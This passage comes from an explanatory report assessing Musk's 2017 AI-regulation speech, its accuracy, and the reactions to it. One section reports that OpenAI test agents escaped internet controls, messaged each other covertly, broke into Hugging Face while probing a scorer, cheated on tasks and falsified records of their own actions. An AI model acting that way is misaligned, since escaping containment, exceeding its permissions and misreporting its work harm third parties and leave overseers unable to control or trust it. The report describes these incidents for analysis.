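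The regulator also has to catch companies that race. Without a fine, racing gains a company 22 whatever its competitor does, so a fine of 30 deters racing only if the regulator catches racers at least about three times in four. Government would therefore need insight to enforce a rule as well as to understand the danger.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a more general model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so a less able team can win by skimping on them. The chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was.

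If no team knows its own ability or its rivals', the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en, where n is the number of teams. The "enmity" e runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. With e and μ both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If e is 0.5 for the two teams, neither cuts corners and the chance falls to zero.

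One of the model's results is awkward for Musk's proposal. When the two bitter enemies know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. The model doesn't include a government, so this result doesn't mean government should remain ignorant. But an agency that gathered information about each company's progress and published it might speed up the race it was trying to slow, so it would probably need to keep some of that information secret.

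Some experimental evidence suggests that competition itself makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's past actions into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Corporate boards have lawyers and more time to think, so the result may not apply fully to them.

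A harder problem is that Musk's claim about the race seems to conflict with his claim about the danger. If AI might kill everyone, shareholders have a reason not to want a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a condition for when racing is worthwhile. It models countries, but the logic also applies to companies. Let A be the value of building AGI first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a careful country still wins against one that races, and c the loss that racing causes both. Racing against a careful rival is worthwhile only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

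If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the threshold is 24. When the harm from the danger is below that, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is above that, each country prefers to be careful if the other is, but will still race if it expects the other to race. So companies that fully believed Musk might need reassurance that the others will be careful more than they need punishment.

Companies might still race because they think the danger is small, because they don't trust their competitors, or because most of the harm would fall on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the last of these reasons. In its model, three racing companies get from automated coding to AI that outperforms human scientists in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. If only one company adopted the slower pace, the others would slow down only part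 of the way, and much of the safety benefit would be lost.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they depend on the assumption that extra time makes AI safer. Gan notes that it may not if most of the danger comes from using a powerful system rather than from rushing to build a stronger one. But Musk was right that a rule for everyone has a clear advantage over a promise from one company.

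### Can government regulate what it doesn't understand?

Ducey objected that Musk wanted regulations before anyone knew what they were dealing with. The British scholar David Collingridge had described a more general version of this problem, which became known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is fairly easy to change early on, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, investments and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

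The state of AI in mid-2017 supports Ducey better than his own gas analogy did. A law drafted that summer to control the most advanced AI might well have targeted the game-playing programs and walking robots that had impressed Musk. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind later chatbots, only a month before Musk spoke, and a state legislator would have had no obvious reason to notice it. DJ Patil, a former White House chief data scientist, raised this problem when he asked Musk the question that gave The Sociable's *What Will You Regulate?* (2017) its title.

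One of Musk's own examples supports the other side. The lantern rule for early cars was proactive regulation, and he thought it should be abolished. He explained the rule by saying that "you never know what those things might do", according to The Singju Post's transcript.

Ducey's analogy also leaves out what happened with natural gas. In March 1937, odorless gas leaked beneath a school in New London, Texas, and exploded, killing nearly 300 pupils and teachers. Texas then required companies to add a smell to the gas. The rule didn't ban natural gas or require legislators to predict the industry's future, so they could have written it before the explosion. Early rules that make a danger easier to notice are much less likely to go wrong than ones that dictate how a technology must work.

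Musk's first step, having government gain insight into AI, was a rule of this kind. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, complained that the press had overlooked this step, and argued that officials should understand AI before anyone decided whether regulation was good or bad. This is a reasonable response to how little regulators know about a technology early on. It doesn't keep the technology from becoming entrenched, because companies would keep building in the meantime.

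The origins of aviation law suggest that learning enough to regulate needn't take long. President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which first met on 27 September 1925. It heard 99 witnesses and reported in just over a month, according to Downs. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act the following May, and the government issued its first detailed rules on 31 December 1926, 15 months after the board first met, as the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* records. Pilots, aircraft and mechanics in interstate commerce had to have licenses.

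AI would be harder than aviation, where much of the industry wanted a law and half the board's witnesses were fliers who could describe the problem from experience. AI companies keep much of their work secret from competitors, so an agency would need legal power to demand information. Its members would also need some independence. Downs points out that Coolidge handpicked a board unlikely to recommend anything radical. A president who shared Musk's fears could just as easily pick one that would.

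The best reply to Collingridge is probably to give the agency, from the start, both the power to investigate and the power to stop dangerous projects, but to let it stop a project only when it finds something specified in advance. Congress could set an expiry date so that it had to review the law. Aviation is a counterexample to Musk's worry that regulations are immortal. Congress rewrote the system of aviation regulation in 1938 and again in 1958, and the board that had controlled airline fares and routes closed at the end of 1984.

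Somebody would still have to decide what counts as dangerous, and neither Musk nor anyone else had a good test for that in 2017. An agency could have started by finding out which companies were trying to build AGI, how quickly they were progressing and how they tested their systems. Little money would have been wasted if the danger turned out to be remote.

### Two different worries about China

Musk's Boeing comparison is a decent but incomplete answer to the fear that regulated companies would relocate to China. Boeing can't escape American safety rules by moving its factories, since it would still need approval to sell its aircraft for use in the United States. The same would be true of an AI company that wanted American customers if AI rules applied to sales, but if the rules applied only to development, the company could do the dangerous work abroad.

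The other worry is that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. The Boeing example doesn't address this worry, because it could happen without any company moving abroad. An American rule that slowed American companies would help their Chinese competitors catch up, like the rule that binds only A in the two-company example. Aguirre and colleagues reported that some AI researchers feared companies overseas would gain this advantage.

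The competitive risk of a pause depends partly on how far ahead American companies are. A six-month pause would shorten a two-year lead but leave them in first place, whereas they could lose the race if they were only two months ahead. Musk didn't mention the size of the lead or the length of the pause.

The case for early regulation also depends on what winning an AI race would be worth. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rival might go to war to prevent that, and the winner might lose control of what it had built. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, in which both countries would rather cooperate but each needs to be confident that the other will. An agreement is therefore possible in principle, but it would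 be hard to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder to cooperate on safety.

Musk's case for regulating AI within one country therefore needs an international part, which he didn't supply in Providence. Without it, the objection that foreign rivals would pull ahead is a strong argument against a long American pause. It is a weak argument against requiring companies to tell the government what they are doing, since that need not slow them down much.

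### What could one state do?

A state law restricting AI development would apply only to work done in that state, and a company could move the work to another state much more easily than to China. If one state slowed its companies while the other 49 did nothing, it might lose the industry without reducing the danger much.

California would have more influence than most states because so many AI companies are there and would find it inconvenient to leave. But any large state could require companies to disclose certain risks before selling AI to its residents. If the courts upheld it, that rule would apply to companies wherever they were based. States could also set conditions on the AI they bought, or make developers liable for some kinds of harm.

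States have sometimes been useful in this way before Congress was ready. They began writing expert standards for food into their laws before the 1906 federal act. In aviation, by contrast, Downs describes the states as slow to act, while defenders of states' rights worried that federal regulation would take away the states' powers.

The simplest step a governor could have taken in 2017 was to appoint a few people to find out what AI companies were working on and report publicly. These investigators would have had trouble getting answers from unwilling companies, but they could have told the legislature which answers it needed the legal power to compel. Their reports could also have given governors more specific information to take to Congress than Musk's warning.

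## How accurate were his facts and predictions?

Musk offered the governors little hard evidence about AI. He mentioned a Go program, some walking robots and the share of jobs in transport, and he got something wrong about each. He made bolder forecasts about cars, the first of which reach their deadline in July 2027. He told his story about AI starting a war only as a hypothetical, but AI agents have since done several of the things in it.

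### AlphaGo

AlphaGo had done most of what Musk said, but he merged two matches. The match "last year" was in March 2016, when the program beat Lee Sedol of South Korea by four games to one. Lee was not the world's top-ranked player. Ke Jie of China had been ranked first since late 2014, and AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in May 2017, seven weeks before the meeting in Providence. It won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The correct account would have been a better example for Musk, because the defeat of the world's best player was still recent news.

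He also said that AlphaGo could now play the top 50 players simultaneously and crush them all. It had never done this. He may have been thinking of the week from 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017, when an improved version played professionals online under the name Master and won 60 games in a row, but it played those games separately. In May 2017 five Chinese professionals played the program as a team, in a single game.

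AlphaGo probably could have done what Musk claimed. The version that beat Ke ran on one machine, so Google could have set up 50 copies, and the online games suggest that those copies would have won nearly every time. But nobody had tried it, so Musk was presenting a reasonable guess as a fact.

### Robots that learn to walk

Musk said that robots could learn to walk from nothing within hours, "way faster than any biological being". Researchers had done something like this, but with simulated bodies.

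That same month, *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) described how a DeepMind team had trained a two-legged walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and gradually does more of whatever earns a reward. The reward was mostly for moving forward. By practising on obstacle courses, the bodies also learned to jump over gaps and steer around walls, and the walker learned to crouch under platforms, although the team did not reward those skills separately.

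All of this happened in a physics simulator, so no one had to reset a robot by hand after it fell. The humanoid's results also varied a lot between training runs, even with the same settings.

Musk was right about the speed, and even understated it slightly. In March, OpenAI, where he was co-chair, had published a faster result in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes by running more than a thousand processes in parallel, for a total of about a week of computing time.

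A physical robot can't practise in a thousand places at once, and its motors and the floor never behave exactly as they do in a simulator. Governors who heard the word "robots" would have pictured physical machines, so the claim was misleading even though the research behind it was real. The comparison with animals was wrong, since a newborn foal usually walks within a couple of hours, although the foal benefits from millions of years of evolution and the simulated humanoid had to learn to move from scratch.

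### Does transport provide 12% of jobs?

Musk told the governors that "something like 12% of jobs are transport". Official figures for 2017 are all lower, though they vary widely depending on what counts as a transport job. The broadest count, from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, includes people who make car parts or work in gas stations. The Department of Energy's *About 11 Million Employees were in Transportation-related Jobs in 2017* (2018) uses a somewhat narrower list of industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts by occupation instead, and groups transport workers with crane operators and people who pack boxes by hand.

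| What the count covers, 2017 | Workers | Share of US workers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and all related industries | 13.3 million | 9.1% | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| Transport and a narrower list of related industries | about 11 million | 7.5% | Department of Energy |
| Transport and material-moving occupations | 10 million | about 7% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| The transport and warehousing industry alone | 5.2 million | 3.5% | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
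| The four largest driving occupations | 3.6 million | about 2.5% | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |

Musk may have remembered an old number, since the share by the broadest measure was 11.3% in 1990. By 2016, the last full year before he spoke, it had fallen to 9.0%.

The last row matters most for his argument, because self-driving vehicles would replace drivers first and would still need people to build, sell and repair them. Its figure is a little low because it leaves out smaller driving occupations and self-employed drivers, including many taxi drivers and truckers. Even so, Musk's 12% greatly exaggerated how many people would lose their jobs if vehicles drove themselves. The error has no bearing on whether AI could end civilization, but 12% was the only number he gave the governors about AI and work.

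### Electric and self-driving cars

Sandoval asked Musk what he wanted energy and vehicles to look like in five to ten years. Musk guessed that in ten years "probably" more than half of new vehicles made in the United States would be electric. He said almost all new cars would be autonomous by then. In 20 years, he said, cars would have no steering wheel, and driving one yourself would be like owning a horse.

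Musk's forecast about electric vehicles will almost certainly fail. AutoSpies' *The Tesla Numbers Are In* (2026) cites an estimate from the research firm Cox Automotive that Americans bought 262,649 new electric vehicles in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 6% of new vehicle sales, and the share would have to rise about eightfold by July 2027 for the forecast to come true. Musk was talking about production rather than sales, but the difference is far too small to change the conclusion.

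The electric share has recently moved the other way. It reached a record 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (Cox Automotive, 2025), but buyers were rushing to claim a $7,500 federal tax credit before it expired that September (Kelley Blue Book, 2025). A year later, quarterly sales were down 39.5%. Kelley Blue Book reported that in January 2026 Cox still expected electric vehicles to make up 8% of the year's sales, which now also looks too high.

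Musk told the governors that "whatever you incent will happen". The rush to buy before the credit ended, and the slump afterwards, fit that remark much better than they fit his forecast. He was also right that China would be ahead of the United States.

His forecast for 2037 also conflicts with his own figures. He said that vehicles on the road would be "overwhelmingly" electric by then, but also that each year's new vehicles amount to only a twentieth to a fifteenth of the total. If the electric share of production had risen steadily from zero in 2017 to 50% in 2027 and 100% in 2037, half of all new vehicles over those 20 years would have been electric. Even if none of them had been scrapped, they would make up only 50% to 67% of the vehicles on the road, which falls short of "overwhelmingly".

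The forecast about autonomy is harder to score because Musk didn't define the word. In his forecasts about cars, he said "fully autonomous" only about the 20-year one, and only when Sandoval asked. He presumably meant cars that drive themselves, since he called the change "a huge transformation". If cars that keep their lane and their distance also count, he may turn out to be roughly right about 2027, but that would have been a modest prediction. Companies such as Waymo carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, but nearly all new cars in 2026 still need a driver who is watching the road.

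Musk's prediction about steering wheels was for 2037, too distant a date for it to be proved wrong soon. New cars still have steering wheels, and the prediction assumed that nearly all new cars would be autonomous by 2027. GeekWire opened its report on the session with his horse comparison, which was probably the most memorable thing he said about cars.

### Which work did AI automate first?

Musk also predicted that transport would be "one of the first things to go fully autonomous". About 11.0 million Americans worked in transport occupations in 2024, up from 8.8 million in 2017, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, though the lists of occupations may not match exactly. The transport and warehousing industry also grew by about a quarter. So far there is no sign of the collapse in driving jobs that he led the governors to expect.

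AI has instead made the most progress with work that people do at a computer, above all writing software. It also does some investigative work. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers used AI agents, which carry out computer tasks largely by themselves, to do much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long records. The researchers called these agents "often-unreliable", so AI had not fully automated even this work.

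The likely reason for the difference is that mistakes do more harm in physical work. A program that writes bad code can test it and try again a minute later, while a self-driving truck that makes a mistake at highway speed may kill somebody. Simulated humanoids learned to walk in minutes largely because they could fall over thousands of times without breaking anything. Musk took fast progress in games and simulators as a sign that machines would soon take over physical work, but that progress helped less with physical work than with any other kind.

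Musk was right that AI would disrupt some jobs, but a governor who acted on his advice in 2017 would have prepared to retrain truck drivers and might have overlooked programmers.

### How much of the war story has happened?

In Musk's hypothetical, an AI with the goal of raising the value of a stock portfolio hacks an airline, sends a false tip and starts a war. The story combines a badly chosen goal, harm as a means to that goal, hacking and false information. By late 2026 there were real examples of all four, though some were much weaker than in his story.

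Researchers already knew in 2017 that badly chosen goals could produce unwanted behavior. Heess and colleagues warned that a naively chosen reward can lead to "surprising results that do not match the expectations of the designer". Their humanoid tended to exploit gaps in its instructions and developed gaits that they found entertaining but unsatisfactory to look at. Their research undercuts Musk's claim about robots but supports this part of his war story, although the gaits were harmless.

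In July 2026, a badly chosen goal contributed to a real attack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these actions were misaligned with the models' assigned tasks.

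METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI to investigate, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the test's tasks were impossible because its designers had made a mistake, and the agents given those tasks often looked for ways to cheat.

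METR concluded that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them as well. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. A month earlier, in late July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models were looking in Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass.

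This closely matches Musk's example of an AI doing harm as a means to an end, and the hacking matches even more closely. Harming Hugging Face was not the agents' goal, just as harming the airline's passengers was not the goal of his hypothetical AI. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's report told Fortune that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

The real case is more worrying than Musk's hypothetical in one respect, because the OpenAI agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Musk's investor had only failed to rule out war, which suggests that better instructions would have prevented it. Musk also imagined a single AI, whereas the OpenAI agents divided up the work, and some risked their own scores by running experiments to help the group.

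Musk's warning about false information is a weaker match for what AI agents have done. Some agents falsified the records of their own actions to fool an automatic scorer. METR found this in about 7% of the records it evaluated, always on a small scale. Musk had described an AI that deceived soldiers and the public, which is much harder and far more dangerous.

METR's conclusion about motive needs some caution because it rests largely on what the agents wrote while working, and the investigators relied on other AI agents to sort through most of that text. But nobody disputes that the break-in happened, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to the news site The Decoder.

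In November 2025 Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for much of the work in a spying campaign. The campaign shows what AI can do, but people chose its goal, so it is not evidence for the part of Musk's story in which nobody wanted the harm.

No AI system is known to have started a war, diverted an airliner or falsely reported an enemy aircraft. Robots are not going down the street killing people. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to get a passing score on a test, and there is no evidence that they sought money or political power. The attack did not come close to threatening civilization.

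One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The first part seems right. Musk feared that government would act only when it was too late, but this fairly serious failure came early enough for people to study it and respond. The second part is a guess, because one incident can't show whether the next will be as survivable.

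## How did the press and technology executives react?

Most people who heard about the speech read about it in a short news story. Reporters gave far more space to Musk's claim that AI could end civilization than to his proposal for an agency that would start by studying AI.

### The first reports

Morris published his article in Fortune at 4:25 p.m. that day, less than two and a half hours after the session was due to begin. He opened with "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and a call for "swift and decisive government intervention". He quoted Musk at length on making every company pause, and summarized Musk's story about AI starting a war. He didn't mention that Musk wanted the government to learn about AI before it made rules, so his readers would have thought that Musk only wanted regulators to step in and stop things.

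The Associated Press also began with the risk to civilization, but about half of its ten short paragraphs covered Tesla's fight with car dealers. In the second paragraph, which began "But first," the agency reported that Musk had asked some governors to lift a different kind of regulation. It didn't accuse him of hypocrisy, though many readers must have drawn that conclusion. It mentioned the idea that government should start by understanding AI in one sentence near the end.

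NPR's report, which KQED carried, led with the "existential threat" and also gave the proposal one sentence. Both news organizations followed that sentence with Musk's prediction that people would be extremely afraid once they knew more. They reported his prediction accurately, but putting it there made the proposed study sound like a way of spreading alarm.

The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* was more playful, with a subheading about "crazed computers". It listed dangers that Musk was ranking below AI, including nuclear annihilation, a flu pandemic and a meteor strike. It also joked that it was hard to understand what AI actually referred to, which was a serious point because anyone drafting a law would have had to define the term. In Nevada, Rindels opened with self-driving cars and reached AI only when the interview "took a foreboding turn". The Boston public radio station WBUR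 led with Musk's plea to regulate before it was "too late".

These reports largely support the complaint Aguirre and colleagues made on 27 July that the agency's first task had been "overlooked". The word is a little strong, since the Associated Press and NPR had each given the task a sentence, but that was little coverage for the only concrete thing Musk had asked for. Musk was partly to blame, because he talked about killer robots unprompted and explained the agency only after two governors pressed him.

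The op-ed also quoted Musk selectively. It included his call for "awareness at the government level" but left out his prediction about fear, which made him sound more open-minded than he was about what the agency would find. Nor was it neutral, since it was written for the Future of Life Institute, which had received $10 million from Musk two years earlier. Still, it raised an issue that reporters could have put to any governor in the room. It predicted that automated vehicles would eliminate millions of jobs, which would affect nearly every state, yet politicians rarely discussed it.

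NPR also relayed criticism that Maureen Dowd had reported in *Vanity Fair* earlier in 2017, before Musk spoke at the meeting in Providence. She wrote that Musk's critics thought he was "interested less in saving the world than in buffing his brand", and that his speeches about AI were part of a sales strategy.

The charge that Musk was promoting himself is hard to test. The warnings got him a lot of attention and may have made his companies seem more important. But he had been giving them for almost three years and had put his own money into safety research. His car company also depended on AI, so telling customers to be afraid of it carried some risk. A mixture of concern and self-promotion seems most likely, though his motives have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

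### Zuckerberg answers from his backyard

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, joined the argument on Sunday 23 July while taking viewers' questions on a live broadcast from his backyard. According to CTV News, one viewer had seen an interview in which Musk called AI his biggest fear for the future, and asked what Zuckerberg thought.

Zuckerberg said he was really optimistic about AI. He said he didn't understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called this in some ways "pretty irresponsible". Axios reported that he expected AI to improve people's lives in many ways within five to ten years. He also argued that opposing AI meant opposing safer cars and better medical diagnosis.

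Zuckerberg's reply didn't answer Musk, who wasn't against AI and was trying to build self-driving cars himself. AI could improve diagnosis within ten years and still become dangerous later. Drugs also save lives, and the government still makes companies test them. Zuckerberg had been asked about Musk's fears, and in the remarks that news outlets quoted, he didn't discuss the proposal for an agency.

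Zuckerberg also offered a caution, which got less attention. Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, quoted him as saying that people could use technology for good or bad, so "you need to be careful about how you build it". Musk would have agreed, but he had told the governors that competition would keep companies from being careful unless a regulator slowed them all down.

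Musk responded on Twitter on 25 July to an article about the broadcast. "I've talked to Mark about this," he wrote. "His understanding of the subject is limited." Someone suggested that he argue his case in a well-written blog post instead.

That evening Zuckerberg wrote a post about the benefits for health care and self-driving cars of deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. He didn't mention Musk, but noted that a Facebook paper had won an award at a "top computer vision conference". Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took this as a hint that Zuckerberg understood the subject perfectly well. The award was good evidence that Facebook employed excellent researchers, but research on getting computers to recognize what is in a picture doesn't show whether much more advanced systems would be safe.

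Musk and Zuckerberg both had money at stake. Facebook used AI to choose what people saw, had hired the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun to run its research, and had a separate unit to turn that research into products. A regulator with the power to make companies pause might have delayed all of this. Musk needed better AI for Tesla's cars and was co-chair of OpenAI, which competed with Facebook for researchers. Since both men depended on AI but reached opposite conclusions, commercial interest can't fully explain either man's view.

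The press treated the quarrel as entertainment. Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, began with "Popcorn, please" and described the tweet as the latest punch in a fight. She called Musk "famously skeptical about AI", and Lui also called him a sceptic. The label was confusing because Musk doubted AI's safety but expected it to become far more powerful than most of his critics did. Readers would have learned almost nothing from two weeks of this coverage about what a regulator might do.

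Two other technology executives had already responded. *AI Scientists reaction to Elon Musk* (AI Business, 2017) collected their remarks along with those of academic critics. Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, objected to stoking fears of a dystopian future and said, "That's not what is really going on!" Pratt was right about 2017, but Musk was talking about what might happen later.

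Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, said, "We will always be in charge of our technology." This prediction was more confident than anything Zuckerberg said. "Always" was too strong, given that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but Brady was not entirely wrong, because people regained control.

### Musk clarifies, then raises the stakes

On a Tesla earnings call on 2 August, Musk tried to correct the impression he had made. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his comments in full. He said that any risk to the public "deserves at least insight from the government", which he distinguished from oversight. He wanted the government to understand what was going on before deciding which rules were appropriate. He was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, which he thought would bring great benefits, and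 he complained about the "straw man, hyperbole things" that people had written.

Musk's August version was the clearest statement of his proposal so far, and it might have been better received if he had opened with it in Providence. His complaint was only partly fair. He had never called for a permanent end to AI development, but he had proposed a compulsory pause in Providence, and much of the hyperbole was his own. The August version omitted the pause. He may have meant it to come later, under oversight, or he may have been backing away from it.

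Late on Friday 11 August, while President Trump was exchanging threats with North Korea, Musk tweeted that AI was "vastly more risk than North Korea". The car site Jalopnik linked the tweet to his speech to the governors and called North Korea the "threat-of-the-week". In a second tweet, Musk wrote that nobody likes being regulated, but that government regulates cars, planes, food and drugs because they can endanger the public, and should regulate AI too. He did not mention the need for government to gain insight into AI first.

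His comparison makes more sense if risk includes how bad an outcome would be, not only how likely it is. To take invented numbers, suppose there was a 10% chance of a war that would kill 10 million people, and a 0.1% chance that AI would kill all 7.5 billion people then alive. The expected number of deaths would be 1 million from the war and 7.5 million from AI, so AI would be the greater risk even though the war was a hundred times more likely. Musk offered no numbers of his own, so his readers could not check whether the risk from AI was "vastly" greater.

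The Independent's headline, *People are far more likely to be killed by artificial intelligence* (Sulleyman, 2017), turned the tweet into a claim about each person's chance of dying. In the example above, that claim would be correct, since an average person would be more likely to die because of AI than in the war. But many readers probably took it to mean that an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear war, which Musk had not said. The comparison had at least caught on, since YouGov (2017) asked its panel on 16 August whether AI or North Korea was more dangerous.

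Later that month, Musk and 115 other robotics and AI specialists, including DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, signed a letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The letter warned of an arms race and of weapons that terrorists could use or hackers could take over. *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017) reports that the press release called for an international ban, while the letter itself was more cautious. The meeting of the UN group it addressed was postponed from 21 August to November.

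The letter had a much clearer target than the speech, because governments could add another category to their existing treaty on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. But it concerned a different danger. In Providence, Musk had worried about an unarmed AI doing harm nobody had asked for, which a ban on killer robots would do nothing to prevent. News stories that presented both as Musk's fears about AI made the two easy to confuse.

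On September 1, Russian President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Three days later Musk tweeted that competition between countries for superiority in AI was, in his opinion, the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI might start the war itself if it decided that striking first was the most likely way to win. He ranked North Korea low among threats to civilization, arguing that launching a nuclear missile would be suicide for its leaders.

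This began to fill a gap in Musk's case to the governors, which had hardly dealt with foreign governments. It also made his original request harder to grant. A president who believed the leading country in AI would dominate the others would be reluctant to let a regulator slow American companies, and Musk still had no proposal for bringing Russia or China into an agreement.

### Did any of this change public opinion?

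Most Americans already supported regulating AI before Musk spoke to the governors. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 Americans and published the results on 11 April 2017. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) reported that 71% wanted national regulation and 67% wanted international regulation. Support was about the same among Republicans (74%) and Democrats (73%), so Governor Ducey's objections didn't reflect the average view in his party.

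Half of those surveyed also agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, which is almost exactly what Musk told Hickenlooper three months later. The figure probably overstates how worried people were. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, and in the same poll 41% called AI safe while 38% called it unsafe. Nearly half had heard little or nothing about AI. Scherer thought many people supported regulation, but not strongly enough to make it a campaign issue.

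AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists several polls from the following year, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, ran a large one in June 2018. The most relevant results are:

| Pollster and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, April 2017 | Should there be national regulations on AI? | 71% yes, 14% no |
| Morning Consult, April 2017 | Is AI humanity's greatest existential threat? | 50% agree, 31% disagree |
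| Brookings, 2018 | Is AI a threat to humans? | 32% yes, 24% no |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, June 2018 | Should people manage AI and robots carefully? | 82% agree |

The questions are different, so the results don't show that support for regulation rose by 11 points or that fear of AI fell by 18. "Carefully managed", the phrase in GovAI's summary, is also so mild that any disagreement is surprising. In the same survey, Americans did not treat the failure of critical AI systems, or the problem of giving AI the right values, as priorities. They were more concerned about surveillance and cyberattacks. If Musk had persuaded the public to worry about losing control of AI, Americans should have given those first two problems higher priority.

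Other polls had similar results. In a Gallup survey for Northeastern University in the autumn of 2017, 76% expected AI to change life fundamentally within ten years, and about three-quarters of those expected the change to be good. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published another Morning Consult poll in which majorities wanted government at least somewhat involved in regulating AI across several industries. Even after three months of headlines, more than half of those respondents said they knew little or nothing about AI.

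Americans also expected powerful AI fairly soon, even before Musk's warning. In the 2018 survey, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person by 2028. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* mentions similar results from a pilot survey on 13 and 14 July 2017, which ended the day before Musk spoke.

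Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans were worried about AI as an existential threat in 2015, and 55% in January 2023. Musk's warnings may have contributed to the increase, but the release of ChatGPT seems a much more likely cause than a speech five and a half years earlier. OpenAI had released it two months before the second survey, and 60% of respondents had heard of it or something similar.

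Only one survey asked people to choose between Musk and Zuckerberg. Blind, an anonymous discussion app for technology workers, polled its users and published the results on HackerNoon. More than 700 took part, and 52% sided with Musk. Even in a random sample, that lead would be too small to show which man had more support, and these respondents had chosen to take part. Among those Blind counted as AI experts, 60% sided with Zuckerberg and 40% with Musk. Zuckerberg may well have been ahead among people who worked on AI, but Blind didn't say how many experts took part.

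Musk and other famous people may have influenced officials more than the public. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the sociologist Vassilis Galanos studied warnings about AI as an existential threat made between 2014 and 2018. He calls the people who issued them "expanding experts", meaning that they were distinguished in other fields but had questionable knowledge of AI. He traces their impact on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

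In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos singled out Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking as influences on policy discussion in those years. He covers dozens of statements by many people, so his work can't isolate the effect of Musk's remarks in Providence. Musk had also been warning about AI since 2014, so officials who mentioned his fears may have been thinking of his remark about summoning a demon or the letter about weapons.

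Galanos's complaint about expertise is fair where Musk made technical claims, several of which were wrong. It is weaker against Musk's argument that some disasters leave no chance to pass a law afterwards, because a person can assess that argument without knowing how to program. Galanos recommends bringing AI experts into policymaking, and the agency Musk described would have needed to hire some before it could gain any insight into AI.

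## What did AI researchers object to, and how have their objections fared?

Most of the AI researchers whom reporters asked about Musk's speech thought he was being alarmist, but they gave different reasons and disagreed about whether AI should be regulated. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington tweeted a single word, "sigh", according to Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*.

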